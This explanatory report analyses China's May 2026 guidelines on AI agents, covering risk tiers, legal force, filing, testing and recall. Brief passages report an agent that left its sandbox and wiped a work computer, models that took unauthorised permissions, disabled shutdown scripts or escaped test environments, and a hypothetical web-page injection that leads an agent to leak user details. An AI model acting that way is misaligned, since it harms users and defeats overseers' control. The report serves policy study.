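# Risk tiers and product recall in China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

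## AI agents, China's regulators and the kinds of rule they issue

China's "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents" (the May 2026 guidelines) are a policy document on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for instance by operating other software. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued them jointly on 8 May 2026. The guidelines have 38 points, most of them about promoting agents. They cover research, technical standards and 19 typical uses, ranging from scientific research to social governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The eleventh point sorts agents by risk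 and provides for filing, testing and product recall in sensitive sectors.

Recall is a familiar remedy for cars and toys, but its meaning is much less clear for software that books train tickets. That depends on what an agent consists of, which authority has power over it, and whether guidelines like these can oblige a company to do anything.

### What an agent is

The three bodies define agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. They also call agents an important form of AI "products and services", which leaves open whether an agent is a product, a service or both.

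The Chinese definition is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms. The standard describes an agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals (quoted in Yang 2024, *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, a slide deck on agent security). A thermostat arguably fits that description but would fall outside the Chinese definition because it has little or no memory. The three bodies do not specify how much memory or autonomy a system needs to count as an agent.

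Suppose someone wants to travel from Beijing to Shanghai on Friday evening for less than 700 yuan. A chatbot replies with a list of trains, and the traveller books one in the railway's app. An agent opens the app itself, picks a train, fills in the traveller's identity number and pays from a stored account. The traveller has a good chance of noticing a chatbot's mistake about the departure time before paying, but if an agent makes the same mistake, somebody has to cancel the booking and recover the money. The agent also needs access to an identity number and a payment account, which the chatbot does not. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner said that agents carry greater privacy risks than chatbots because of their broad data access and high autonomy, according to the OECD's *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner Warns of Agentic AI Privacy Risks* (2026).

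Underneath, an agent of this sort runs in a loop. A model reads the request and proposes a step, such as searching for Friday's trains. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model reads that and proposes the next step, until the task is complete or something stops it. Five parts matter:

- the model, usually a large language model, which interprets the request and chooses each step
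- the instructions, which the developer (and sometimes the user) writes to tell the model what its job is and what to avoid
- the tools, meaning the apps, websites, payment systems and other programs that the agent can operate
- the permissions, which fix what the agent may do with those tools: read a calendar but not delete from it, say, or spend up to 700 yuan
- the memory, where the agent keeps the user's preferences and the results of earlier tasks

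Any of these can be faulty, and they often come from different suppliers. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes an agent built on Tencent's WorkBuddy platform by an employee of the dairy company Mengniu who had no programming background. The agent asks farm workers about a sick cow and suggests a diagnosis. If it began to give bad advice, the cause might be the model, the platform, the veterinary literature the employee drew on or the way he set the agent up, and it would not be obvious who the agent's "producer" was.

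Point 6 of the guidelines, which covers permissions, calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone (full English text in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The user keeps a right to know about decisions the agent takes alone and the final say over them. But Point 6 does not specify which decisions belong in each group, so it is unclear whether an agent must ask again before it pays for the train ticket.

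### The three bodies and the sector regulators

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes CAC as China's internet and cybersecurity regulator in the text accompanying *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, its translation of CAC's guidance on AI in government offices. CAC also runs the filing system for generative AI services, so most providers of online AI already deal with it.

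NDRC, the economic planning agency, is mostly concerned with investment and getting new technology into use, but it also has some coercive powers. In late April 2026, its office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

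MIIT oversees telecommunications, electronics and software. Phones and similar equipment need its approval to connect to public networks, which gives it control over hardware that the other two regulators lack. In November 2026 it announced it would strengthen this control for devices with agents, according to China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). It also has a large role in technical standards.

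None of the three issuing bodies runs hospitals or the police, and under point 11 CAC is to work with the "relevant regulators" in sensitive sectors. In healthcare these would presumably be the National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals, and the National Medical Products Administration, which approves medical devices. The Ministry of Public Security is the obvious partner for policing, and banks and transport have their own regulators. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees product quality and most recalls in China, is not among the issuing bodies, although the document provides for recalls.

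### Which rules can bind a company

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws above the administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government), and ranks both above the rules of individual ministries. Provinces and cities also make regulations and rules, but these matter less here. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which punishments each level of rule can carry. Standards are technical texts that fall somewhat outside this hierarchy, and their force comes from other sources.

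| Instrument | Who issues it | New duties for companies? | New penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Yes, of every kind |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, within the constitution and the laws | Yes, except restrictions on personal freedom |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or similar bodies | Only with a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order | Where no law or regulation exists: warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines. Otherwise only details of existing penalties |
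| "Opinions", notices and other policy documents | Any level of government | Not on their own | No |
| Mandatory standard | State Council or an agency it authorises | Yes, because the law requires compliance | No; the penalties are in the laws |
| Recommended standard | Government standards bodies | Only if a rule or contract invokes it | No |

The May 2026 guidelines belong in the fourth row. They are "opinions", which are not among the types of legislation in the Legislation Law, and under Article 16 of the penalty law, a document below the level of a rule cannot create new penalties. In the closing part of the guidelines, the three bodies promise to coordinate, refine supporting policies and evaluate progress, but they do not threaten fines. Ministries also use opinions for ordinary industrial policy, as in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions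 on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

By contrast, the interim measures on AI services that imitate human companions, which CAC also issued with four other departments, are a departmental rule. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Fudan University, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). A departmental rule requires a ministerial meeting and an order signed by the head of the department. It can set out duties and penalties within the limits in the table.

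An order to repair or recall a faulty product is arguably a correction rather than a punishment (Article 28 of the penalty law deals separately with orders to rectify), so the ban on new penalties might not cover it. But such an order adds to a company's obligations. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, even a departmental rule cannot add obligations, or enlarge the powers of the department that issues it, without a basis in higher-level law, and opinions can hardly do more than a rule. If CAC wants to order the recall of an agent, it needs a power that another law or regulation already gives to it or to a sector regulator, or a new power.

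The guidelines can still influence what organisations do. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, sees their main audience as governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and the large platforms. Those bodies can use them as a basis for piloting, testing and rolling out agents, he argues, according to a digest of Caixin's analysis, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A public hospital that buys an agent will probably write the guidelines' expectations into its contract. Companies that depend on regulators' goodwill also have reason to comply early. But a company that ignores the guidelines breaks no law unless another rule covers the same conduct.

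### Standards, filing and recall

By law, a company may not sell a product that fails to meet the technical requirements of a mandatory standard. A recommended standard is voluntary, though a rule, a tender or a contract can make it compulsory in practice. In point 3, the three bodies "support the formulation of" mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which commits them to helping develop such standards but does not create any.

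The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), CAC, NDRC and the national standards agency had already listed agents as a separate category of AI standards in their *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which set a goal of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. On 1 July 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a practice guideline on how to assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely. The guideline, summarised in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, is advice to users and organisations and ranks below a formal standard.

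Filing (*bei'an*) means registering a product or service with an authority and submitting documents about it. In law it differs from a licence, which a company must obtain before it may act. In practice the authority can ask questions, demand changes or delay processing the documents, and filing then works much like a licence.

In a recall, a producer acts, voluntarily or under order, to remove a defect from products already in use by repairing, replacing, taking back or disabling them. A withdrawal only ends the supply and may have nothing to do with a defect. If a company stops offering a faulty agent for download, it has withdrawn the agent, but copies already on people's computers may keep running with the fault.

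### Why the guidelines came in May 2026

The three bodies present the guidelines as a way of carrying out the State Council's plan *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published in August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. It sets targets for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Alongside these targets, the plan calls for work on AI legislation and for better systems of security assessment and filing.

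The 70% target is hard to check because the plan combines devices and agents in a single figure and the target has no stated counting method. The nearest available number is from a survey by the Shaqiu think tank, which Xinhua cited in November 2026. It found that 40.3% of Chinese enterprises used agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024. That figure counts only companies and may not be what the planners had in mind, but it shows how fast agents were spreading when the guidelines came out.

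Agents were spreading among consumers too. Some months earlier, a dispute had begun over the first smartphone with an agent built into its operating system. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, treats it as an early sign of the data privacy and security questions that agents raise everywhere. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, drew much wider public attention to agents.

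On the day of publication, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) explained the regulator's reasons in the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official said that cloud agents and assistants built into phones and other devices were appearing quickly and reaching large-scale use, and that their high autonomy and extensive permissions brought three security risks: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour. An agent booking the train ticket might pass the traveller's identity number to the wrong website, buy a first-class seat without approval, or keep booking after the traveller has told it to stop. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua in November that much the same three risks were still holding back large-scale deployment.

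Legislation would have taken longer. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI law. Wang has argued that narrow "small-incision" laws can deal with the typical risks while products are changing so quickly.

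## What the May 2026 guidelines say about risk

Nearly everything in the guidelines about treating some agents more strictly than others is in point 11, which is three sentences long in Geopolitechs' translation. Regulators are to prudently sort agents by "application scenarios and potential impacts". Point 11 then describes two groups, "sensitive sectors and key industries" (the upper tier) and lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work (the lower tier).

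### The wording of point 11

In the upper tier, CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which application scenarios are permissible, and to apply "measures such as" filing, testing and product recall. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a regulator could add an audit, and it need not use every measure on every agent. These decisions and measures must comply with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements and security standards. A health regulator that already has the power to test medical software can therefore use it on an agent, but point 11 does not give such a power to a regulator that lacks one.

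Deciding which scenarios are permissible could matter more to companies than recall, but it is unclear how much control this gives the regulators. It might mean that nobody may use an agent in a sensitive sector until the regulators have opened that particular use, or only that they pick some uses for early trials and leave the others alone for now. Point 37 fits the milder reading better because it calls for pilot programmes to open up key scenarios in critical sectors. A general ban with exceptions would also need a legal basis that the guidelines lack. The three bodies do not explain what should happen to agents that hospitals and banks were already using in May 2026.

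In the lower tier, regulators are less directly involved. Providers check their own compliance and report information, platforms manage the agents they distribute, and industry bodies write rules of conduct (points 13 and 14 add some detail, including voluntary credit ratings). Point 11 calls for better tools for evaluating and testing agents, which providers would need for self-assessment. The reporting duty is vague. For example, a provider that finds its agent has been double-booking restaurant tables may have to report this, but it is unclear whether it should tell CAC, the app store or the customers.

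Laws and guidelines still apply to the lower tier, however. Point 11 does not exempt anyone from the laws on personal information or consumer protection. Points 5 to 10, which cover matters such as ethics, permissions and supply-chain security, do not distinguish between the tiers.

The guidelines lack several things one would expect in a risk-based scheme. They set no number of users, sum of money or degree of autonomy that moves an agent from one tier to the other. Regulators have no deadline for deciding which sectors are sensitive, and companies face no penalty under point 11 for ignoring it. Recall appears nowhere else in the 38 points, and the three bodies do not define a defect or explain what a company must do when it recalls an agent.

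The guidelines also do not cover agents that fall between the tiers. Elsewhere, the three bodies promote agents that mark homework, help people find jobs and manage bids for contracts. These can do more harm than a game, but schools and recruitment are not clearly "sensitive sectors" either. The heading of point 11 refers to "tiered and classified" governance, but the point contains only two broad classes and no scale for ranking the agents within them.

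### Which sectors are in the upper tier

Point 3 of the guidelines mentions healthcare, transport, media and public security only as examples of fields for future mandatory standards. A common summary combines this with point 11 and says that agents in these four sectors face filing, testing, recall and mandatory standards, but point 11 does not list any upper-tier sectors.

If the list in point 3 defined the upper tier, that tier would exclude banks and courts, which is hard to believe. In the commentary accompanying its translation, Geopolitechs expects much stricter treatment for agents in finance, healthcare, government services, courts, transport, energy and public security. That prediction is sensible, but point 3 omits four of those seven sectors and includes media, which the prediction leaves out.

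The work of the standards bodies gives a few more clues. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, says that in July 2026 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, invited participants to help draft documents on the security of AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. In the same month *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, reported on a programme of 146 national AI standards that SAMR runs with MIIT and others. The programme includes safety standards for finance, education, health and emergency management. Healthcare is on all of these lists, and finance is on all of them except point 3. A company that makes agents for hospitals or banks should probably prepare for the upper tier, but there is much less evidence about agents for schools or power stations.

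### Point 6 sorts decisions

Point 6 is a separate scheme from point 11 because it applies to decisions rather than agents. It divides decisions into three groups: those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make alone. A single agent will usually face decisions from all three groups. For example, an agent that books train tickets might search the timetable alone and need authorisation to pay, while only the traveller decides whether to make the trip. An agent in a bank would also face all three kinds of decision.

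Points 6 and 11 set out separate schemes. The guidelines contain no ladder of risk levels, and the three bodies do not ban agents from acting alone in any sector. The digest of Caixin's analysis, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes the groups in point 6 as "three decision-making tiers", and some commentary merges them with point 11 into a ladder with automation banned at the top.

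A product designer who believed the merged version might remove every automatic step from a hospital agent, including steps that nobody wants to approve by hand, such as opening the next scan in a queue. They might also think that a shopping agent has no restrictions because it is in the lower tier, when point 6 applies to it in full.

In hospitals, the "user" who keeps the final say under point 6 is presumably the doctor, since the doctor operates the agent. But the patient lives with the result, and point 6 gives patients no role unless they use the agent themselves.

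### Four agents

CCTV News's *智能体多场景“上岗”* (2026) describes an agent at Beijing Tiantan Hospital that drafts reports on head CT scans. The hospital produces 400 to 500 of these reports a day. Reading a scan takes a person 15 to 20 minutes, while the agent writes a draft in under a minute. The drafts are close to 90% accurate overall, and radiologists check and correct them. If that accuracy figure counts whole reports, the radiologists have to correct at least 40 a day.

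This diagnosis assistant almost certainly belongs in the upper tier, although that is an inference from the other points and common sense. It is unclear how finely the regulators will divide healthcare. Drafting a report for a radiologist and giving a diagnosis directly to a patient could count as one scenario or two. Point 26 suggests two, since it calls for better agents for image analysis and diagnostic reasoning but says that agents that advise patients before a consultation, or interpret reports for them, should develop only "gradually".

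An entertainment companion, an agent that chats and plays games with its user, is the easiest of the four to place because point 11 gives daily entertainment as one of its two examples of lower-risk fields. But point 5 warns about addiction and emotional dependence among children and old people, which are the likely risks of such an agent. The provider also has legal duties despite being in the lower tier, because the binding interim measures on AI services that imitate human companions apply.

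A shopping agent that makes payments is much harder to classify. Point 22 promotes agents for online shopping and bill payment alongside those for navigation and office work, which suggests that the three bodies see them as everyday tools. But shopping is not among the examples in point 11, and an agent that can empty a bank account has a large potential impact on its user. A financial regulator could argue that making payments is finance, whoever does it. Nearly every useful shopping agent would then be in the upper tier, which would be odd given that point 22 promotes them. The regulators could instead leave the agent in the lower tier and rely on the payment company, which they already supervise, to catch suspicious transactions.

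Industry guidance does not settle the matter. In June 2026, Xinhua's website, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a research institute under MIIT) and other organisations published a security guide for assistant agents. According to Xinhua, the guide calls for compulsory human review of operations that involve money, at least in financial services. It is unclear whether a 30-yuan lunch order counts as a financial service, and having a person review every lunch order would defeat the purpose of the agent.

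The fourth case is a general office agent used in a hospital. Office work is a lower-risk field under point 11, but a hospital is probably part of a sensitive sector. If the purchasing department uses the agent to write up its meetings, the lower tier seems right. But point 26 treats record management and surgery scheduling as healthcare uses, so if someone asks the agent to tidy up patient records or reschedule operations, it arguably moves to the upper tier even though the software hasn't changed.

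The provider may never find out that this has happened. Point 11 does not make anyone responsible for noticing, or specify whether the hospital or the provider would have to file the agent. A recall would also be awkward, because if the agent turned out to be bad at scheduling operations, regulators would have to decide whether a law firm that uses it for meeting minutes should lose it as well.

### Sorting by use or by what an agent can do

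The main argument for sorting by use is that the harm from a mistake depends on where it happens. An invented detail might improve a fantasy game but ruin a CT report. Sector regulators also know what a bad outcome looks like in their field and already have some legal powers there. Uses are also fairly stable. A provider might replace the model inside an agent every few months, which changes what the agent can do, but its use, such as reading head scans, stays the same.

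Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told a computing conference in October 2026 about an agent that wiped all the data on a student's work computer. Xu's student had asked the agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage, but it used the work computer instead, according to *China Youth Daily*'s *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026). Point 11 would not obviously put this agent in the upper tier. The loss happened because the agent could reach a computer that it should have left alone, and had little to do with the sector.

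The official in the Cyberspace Administration of China's Q&A attributed the risks of AI agents to their high autonomy and high permissions, but neither is a criterion in point 11. Both could be considered under "potential impacts", since an agent with more access can do more damage. However, the three bodies do not make this connection, and their examples for the lower tier are all fields of use.

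Sorting by use works especially badly for general-purpose agents, because their providers do not know at release what people will do with them. In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team proposed in *Nature* to match the rules instead to a profile of each agent's autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. 学术头条's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026) explains that two systems can both count as agents although one only places stones on a simulated board and the other can make payments and operate a computer. The team profiled four systems, including the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars, and derived different requirements for them. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association is drafting a standard along related lines, *Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026).

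Capability is also a flawed criterion. The agent at Tiantan Hospital would presumably score low on autonomy and generality, since it does one narrow job and doctors check its work. But if it misses a brain bleed and a tired radiologist does too, the patient may die. Capabilities are hard to measure and change with every update.

Permissions are easier to check than skill. An inspector can look up whether an agent has access to a payment account, whereas measuring how well it plans takes a laboratory. One speaker at the October conference proposed that AI systems should be free to use tools but never to extend their own permissions, a limit that makes sense in any sector. But users can grant an agent new permissions after release. Instructions are also a poor substitute for technical limits. The student's agent, for example, had been told to stay in the sandbox. Wei Tao, the chief technology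 security officer of Ant Group, told the conference that agents work mainly in natural language, which is too ambiguous to define the limits of control precisely. So if regulators sorted agents by permissions, they would need to count everything an agent can reach, whatever its instructions.

For the four agents above, the two approaches give quite different results:

| Agent | Sorted by use | Sorted by permissions |
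|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis assistant that drafts reports | Upper tier, almost certainly | Low: it reads scans and writes drafts |
| Entertainment companion | Lower tier | Low, unless it can spend money, though its memory may hold intimate details |
| Shopping agent that pays | Unclear | High: it has the user's address and payment account |
| Office agent in a hospital | Depends on whether the task or the building counts | Often high: files, email and perhaps patient records |

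Whether use or permissions are the better guide to an agent's risk depends largely on the kind of failure one is worried about. Diagnosis assistants mostly fail by giving a wrong answer that a person then acts on, and use is a good guide to that danger. Shopping agents mostly fail by doing something before anyone can stop them, and permissions are a better guide to that. A scheme that considers only one of these criteria will therefore misjudge some agents. The documents that have followed the guidelines combine several criteria.

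### Framework 3.0 and the draft grading standard

On 14 September 2026 TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework, written under CAC's guidance, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body, so its views on risk carry some weight. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recommends grading risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, among other things, and matching the safeguards to the grade. Only the scenario is an explicit criterion in point 11.

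The harm an everyday agent can do depends partly on how many people use it. The AI assistant Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users by October 2026, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026). If a fault in a shopping agent of that size cost one user in ten thousand 100 yuan, some 38,000 people would lose a total of 3.8 million yuan, even though the agent might well be in the lower tier.

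The previous version, from September 2025, had already introduced grading principles (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The May 2026 version adds a list of risks specific to agents and an appendix on managing them. The list covers the abuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and false or stolen memories. TC260 also warns that, to complete a task, a model may acquire permissions without authorisation. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of some that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. These risks come from the model and its access, and would be much the same in an office as in a clinic.

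Like the guidelines, the framework is not binding. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies against. That gives companies an incentive to follow it, but a regulator could punish a company that fell short only if the company had also broken some other rule.

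A draft national standard that TC260 had released on 15 July 2026 is closer to a working method. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would first classify an AI application by three attributes:

- its scenario, such as finance or education
- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- its capability, including how autonomous it is

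They would then grade it by the probability and severity of harm, on a five-level scale from "low" to "extraordinarily major". If several grades could apply, the strictest would determine the overall level.

This last rule would help grade the office agent in the hospital. If writing minutes is low-risk and scheduling operations is a major risk, the application as a whole presumably gets the higher grade. The rule could also burden providers of general-purpose agents, because one sensitive use might raise the grade for all users. Providers would then have a reason to forbid hospital use in their terms of service, even if hospitals ignored them.

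The draft standard alone does not fill the gaps in point 11. National standards of this type are usually recommended rather than mandatory, though China Briefing expects regulators to use this one as a benchmark and state-owned companies to include it in their tenders. Point 11 also has two tiers while the draft has five levels, so regulators would still have to decide at which level filing and recall begin.

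The June guide for assistant agents also has five levels, L1 to L5, but they measure how well protected an agent is, not how dangerous it is. An L5 agent has the strongest defences, and a buyer is supposed to choose a level that suits the risk of the intended use.

### The position in December 2026

Seven months after the guidelines came out, the upper tier was still mostly an outline. The regulators do not appear to have published a national list of sensitive sectors or a filing rule specifically for upper-tier agents. Beijing's city government issued ten measures on agents in late summer, but according to *Science and Technology Daily*, these commit the city only to "explore" a system of graded supervision. The city would probably have promised to implement a national scheme if one had existed.

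Meanwhile, filing continues under older rules. The same report mentions that the phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao have already gone through filing in Beijing, presumably under the system for generative AI services. Everyday products like these would probably fall in the lower tier, where point 11 does not call for filing, so the tiers are a poor guide to who has to file today.

Testing shows a similar pattern. MIIT's November notice on devices with preinstalled agents covers phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms equipment. It requires risk assessment and improves network-access testing, according to Xinhua. The notice sorts agents by device, and people mostly use phone agents for tasks such as shopping and messaging. MIIT could act because it already controlled network access. So far, the powers a regulator had before May 2026 have mattered more than an agent's tier.

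There is no sign yet of a mandatory standard for agents in any of the sectors in point 3. The main national standards on agents are a series of seven, published in June 2026, on how agents identify themselves, find each other, exchange information and call tools. Their code, GB/Z, marks them as voluntary technical guidance. Rules needed for the shopping agent are also missing. Liu Xiangang, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said in July that there were still no basic standards for auditing agents or for their transactions, Xinhua reported.

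Some time before mid-October, MIIT asked for comments on proposals to draft a batch of industry standards covering AI safety governance, interfaces for agents, and secure use of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools (Radar Finance's *AI智能体标准立项* (2026)). The safety standards for health, finance, education and emergency management in SAMR's programme are more relevant to point 3, but it is unclear whether any of them will be mandatory.

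The lower tier has gaps too, because self-assessment depends on the tests available to companies. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails still needed to be built up (CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Small companies may therefore not know how to assess their agents, even if they want to do so honestly.

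A law could give the tiers legal force. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 covers AI in general, common elements (such as data, algorithms, computing power and supply-chain security) and "key application scenarios". A binding list of upper-tier uses and a power to order recalls would fit naturally in the part on scenarios. Until such a law is passed, regulators have to rely on rules about other subjects, such as telecoms equipment, medical devices or online services.

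## Filing and testing: the system for generative AI services

Of those older rules, the ones on generative AI services matter most for filing. CAC has run a filing system for these services since August 2023. Point 11 of the May 2026 guidelines doesn't specify a dossier, test or deadline for filing an agent, so a regulator who had to design a filing process quickly would probably start from this system.

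### Who must file

The legal basis for the system is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a departmental rule that CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", roughly the power to influence what many people think or do. Regulators read this phrase broadly, so the maker of almost any public chatbot should expect to file.

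If a company offers its own model, it files nationally with CAC. If its app only calls a model that is already on file, for instance through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), it registers with its local cyberspace office instead. Many small companies build their agents on someone else's model, so they would register locally.

Algorithms require separate filings. According to the law firm Han Kun, this requirement applies to providers of recommendation algorithms with the same influence on public opinion, and to both providers and technical suppliers of "deep synthesis" (synthetic voices, faces and similar content). One chatbot can therefore need more than one filing. On 9 November 2026, CAC merged the procedures into a single website that handles generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis, blockchain and other new technologies. The list is open-ended but does not name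 agents.

These entry conditions don't fit agents well. An agent that books train tickets has little influence on public opinion, but it can spend the user's money. Only radiologists use the agent at Tiantan Hospital, so it arguably falls outside the Interim Measures, even though it is one of the clearest candidates for the upper tier. If regulators want filing to cover the upper tier, they will need a different test for who has to file.

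### The dossier and the tests

The filing normally consists of an application form, a security assessment report, the service agreement with users, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it.

TC260 set the pass marks in its basic security requirements for generative AI services, which it published in 2024 and which have since become a recommended national standard. They list 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medical information. The 2024 version has these main tests:

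| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of about 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of about 500 | At least 95% refused |
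| Sensitive but legitimate questions | 300 questions, from a bank of about 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is meant to stop models from passing by refusing everything. A model that declined to discuss Chinese history at all would do very well on the fourth test but fail the fifth.

### From the province to the public list

The filing itself goes roughly as follows:

1. The company submits its dossier to the cyberspace office of its province.
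2. The provincial office checks the documents, usually tries out the service with its own questions, and sends the dossier back if it wants changes.
3. CAC reviews the dossier with other departments and either issues a filing number or asks for more work.
4. CAC publishes the service's name in one of its periodic lists, and the provider displays the model's name and number in the product.

A company can develop a model and test it internally before completing these steps, but regulators do not let it open the service to the public until then. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are less strict, since they give a provider ten working days after launch to file.

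By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were added in September and October. Three of the new filings were for AI services that run on phones. A July batch of seven phone services included Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi and the Doubao model on Nubia phones, according to 钛媒体's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务备案信息*. So companies already take some products with agent features through this system as generative AI services.

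CAC lists only the services that pass, so refusals are hard to count. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first review for reasons its staff did not fully understand, and that the process took months. Senchen Zhisuan, a consultancy in Dongguan, advertises a 98% pass rate for its clients' algorithm filings and warns of repeated reviews and rejections. The advertisement is poor evidence for that figure, but few companies would pay for such help if filing only meant sending in a form.

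The formal penalties for failing to file are modest. Under the algorithm rules, a provider that refuses to correct the failure can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and have its updates suspended. The Interim Measures let regulators suspend a generative AI service, which would hurt most companies more. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing made an AI writing website switch off its writing function for 15 days after the site generated prohibited content.

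In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, CAC also dealt with more than 14,000 violating products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had ever been filed or registered. It suggests that a large part of the market first deals with the regulator after launch, although the total combines different kinds of violations and so doesn't show how many companies skip filing.

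### What a test of answers misses

All the tests in the table concern a model's training data and its answers. This makes sense for chatbots, which do harm through their answers. But an agent can also do harm through its actions, and a commentary on Huanqiu gives faulty automatic trades and wrongly scheduled equipment as examples. An assessor could miss both problems even after reading many of the agent's answers.

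The train-ticket agent's model might refuse every improper question and still press the payment button twice when the railway's website is slow. This fault in tool use appears only when the agent works with a real or simulated website. The agent's permissions also matter, because the double click costs 700 yuan if the agent can pay but nothing if it can only fill in the form. An agent with an old identity number in its memory may book correctly for a new user but wrongly for one who renewed a passport last month, and a question set that starts from a blank conversation will never reveal this error.

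Pass marks for single answers are misleading for long tasks, because they don't measure how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, well above the 90% required for answers. If a booking takes 20 steps and errors are independent, the agent completes only 0.99^20, or about 82%, of its bookings without an error. The share that succeed could be higher, because the agent may notice and repair some errors.

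An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, such as to send the traveller's details elsewhere. The question bank could include such text, but the assessor would have to judge what the agent does next instead of what it writes.

MIIT has moved some way towards this kind of test. Its November 2026 notice on devices with preinstalled agents covers data security and how agents use permissions and carry out tasks, Xinhua reported. For other agents, a useful filing would at least list the agent's tools, its permissions and the actions that need the user's approval, and include results from complete tasks in a simulated environment. The existing question sets would still be necessary because agents also talk to users, but they would be a smaller part of the filing.

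### Swapping the model: a worked example

An agent is also harder to define than a chatbot because so many of its parts can change after filing. For example, a travel company might offer the ticket agent to the public using Model A from an outside supplier, then switch to the cheaper Model B in March. Both models are on file with CAC, and the agent's instructions, tools and permissions stay the same.

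Under the current system, the company has registered the agent locally because it calls a filed model. After the swap, it must change the notice in its app because CAC requires providers to display the name and number of the model they use. It probably has to update its registration too. But the filing rules do not clearly require anyone to test the agent again, because Model B has already passed its own question tests.

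Suppose that with Model A, the agent paid without approval in one booking out of 10,000. Model B sometimes treats "less than 700 yuan" as permission to pay, so the agent now pays without approval in one booking out of 500. If the agent handles 100,000 bookings a month, unapproved payments rise from 10 to 200 a month.

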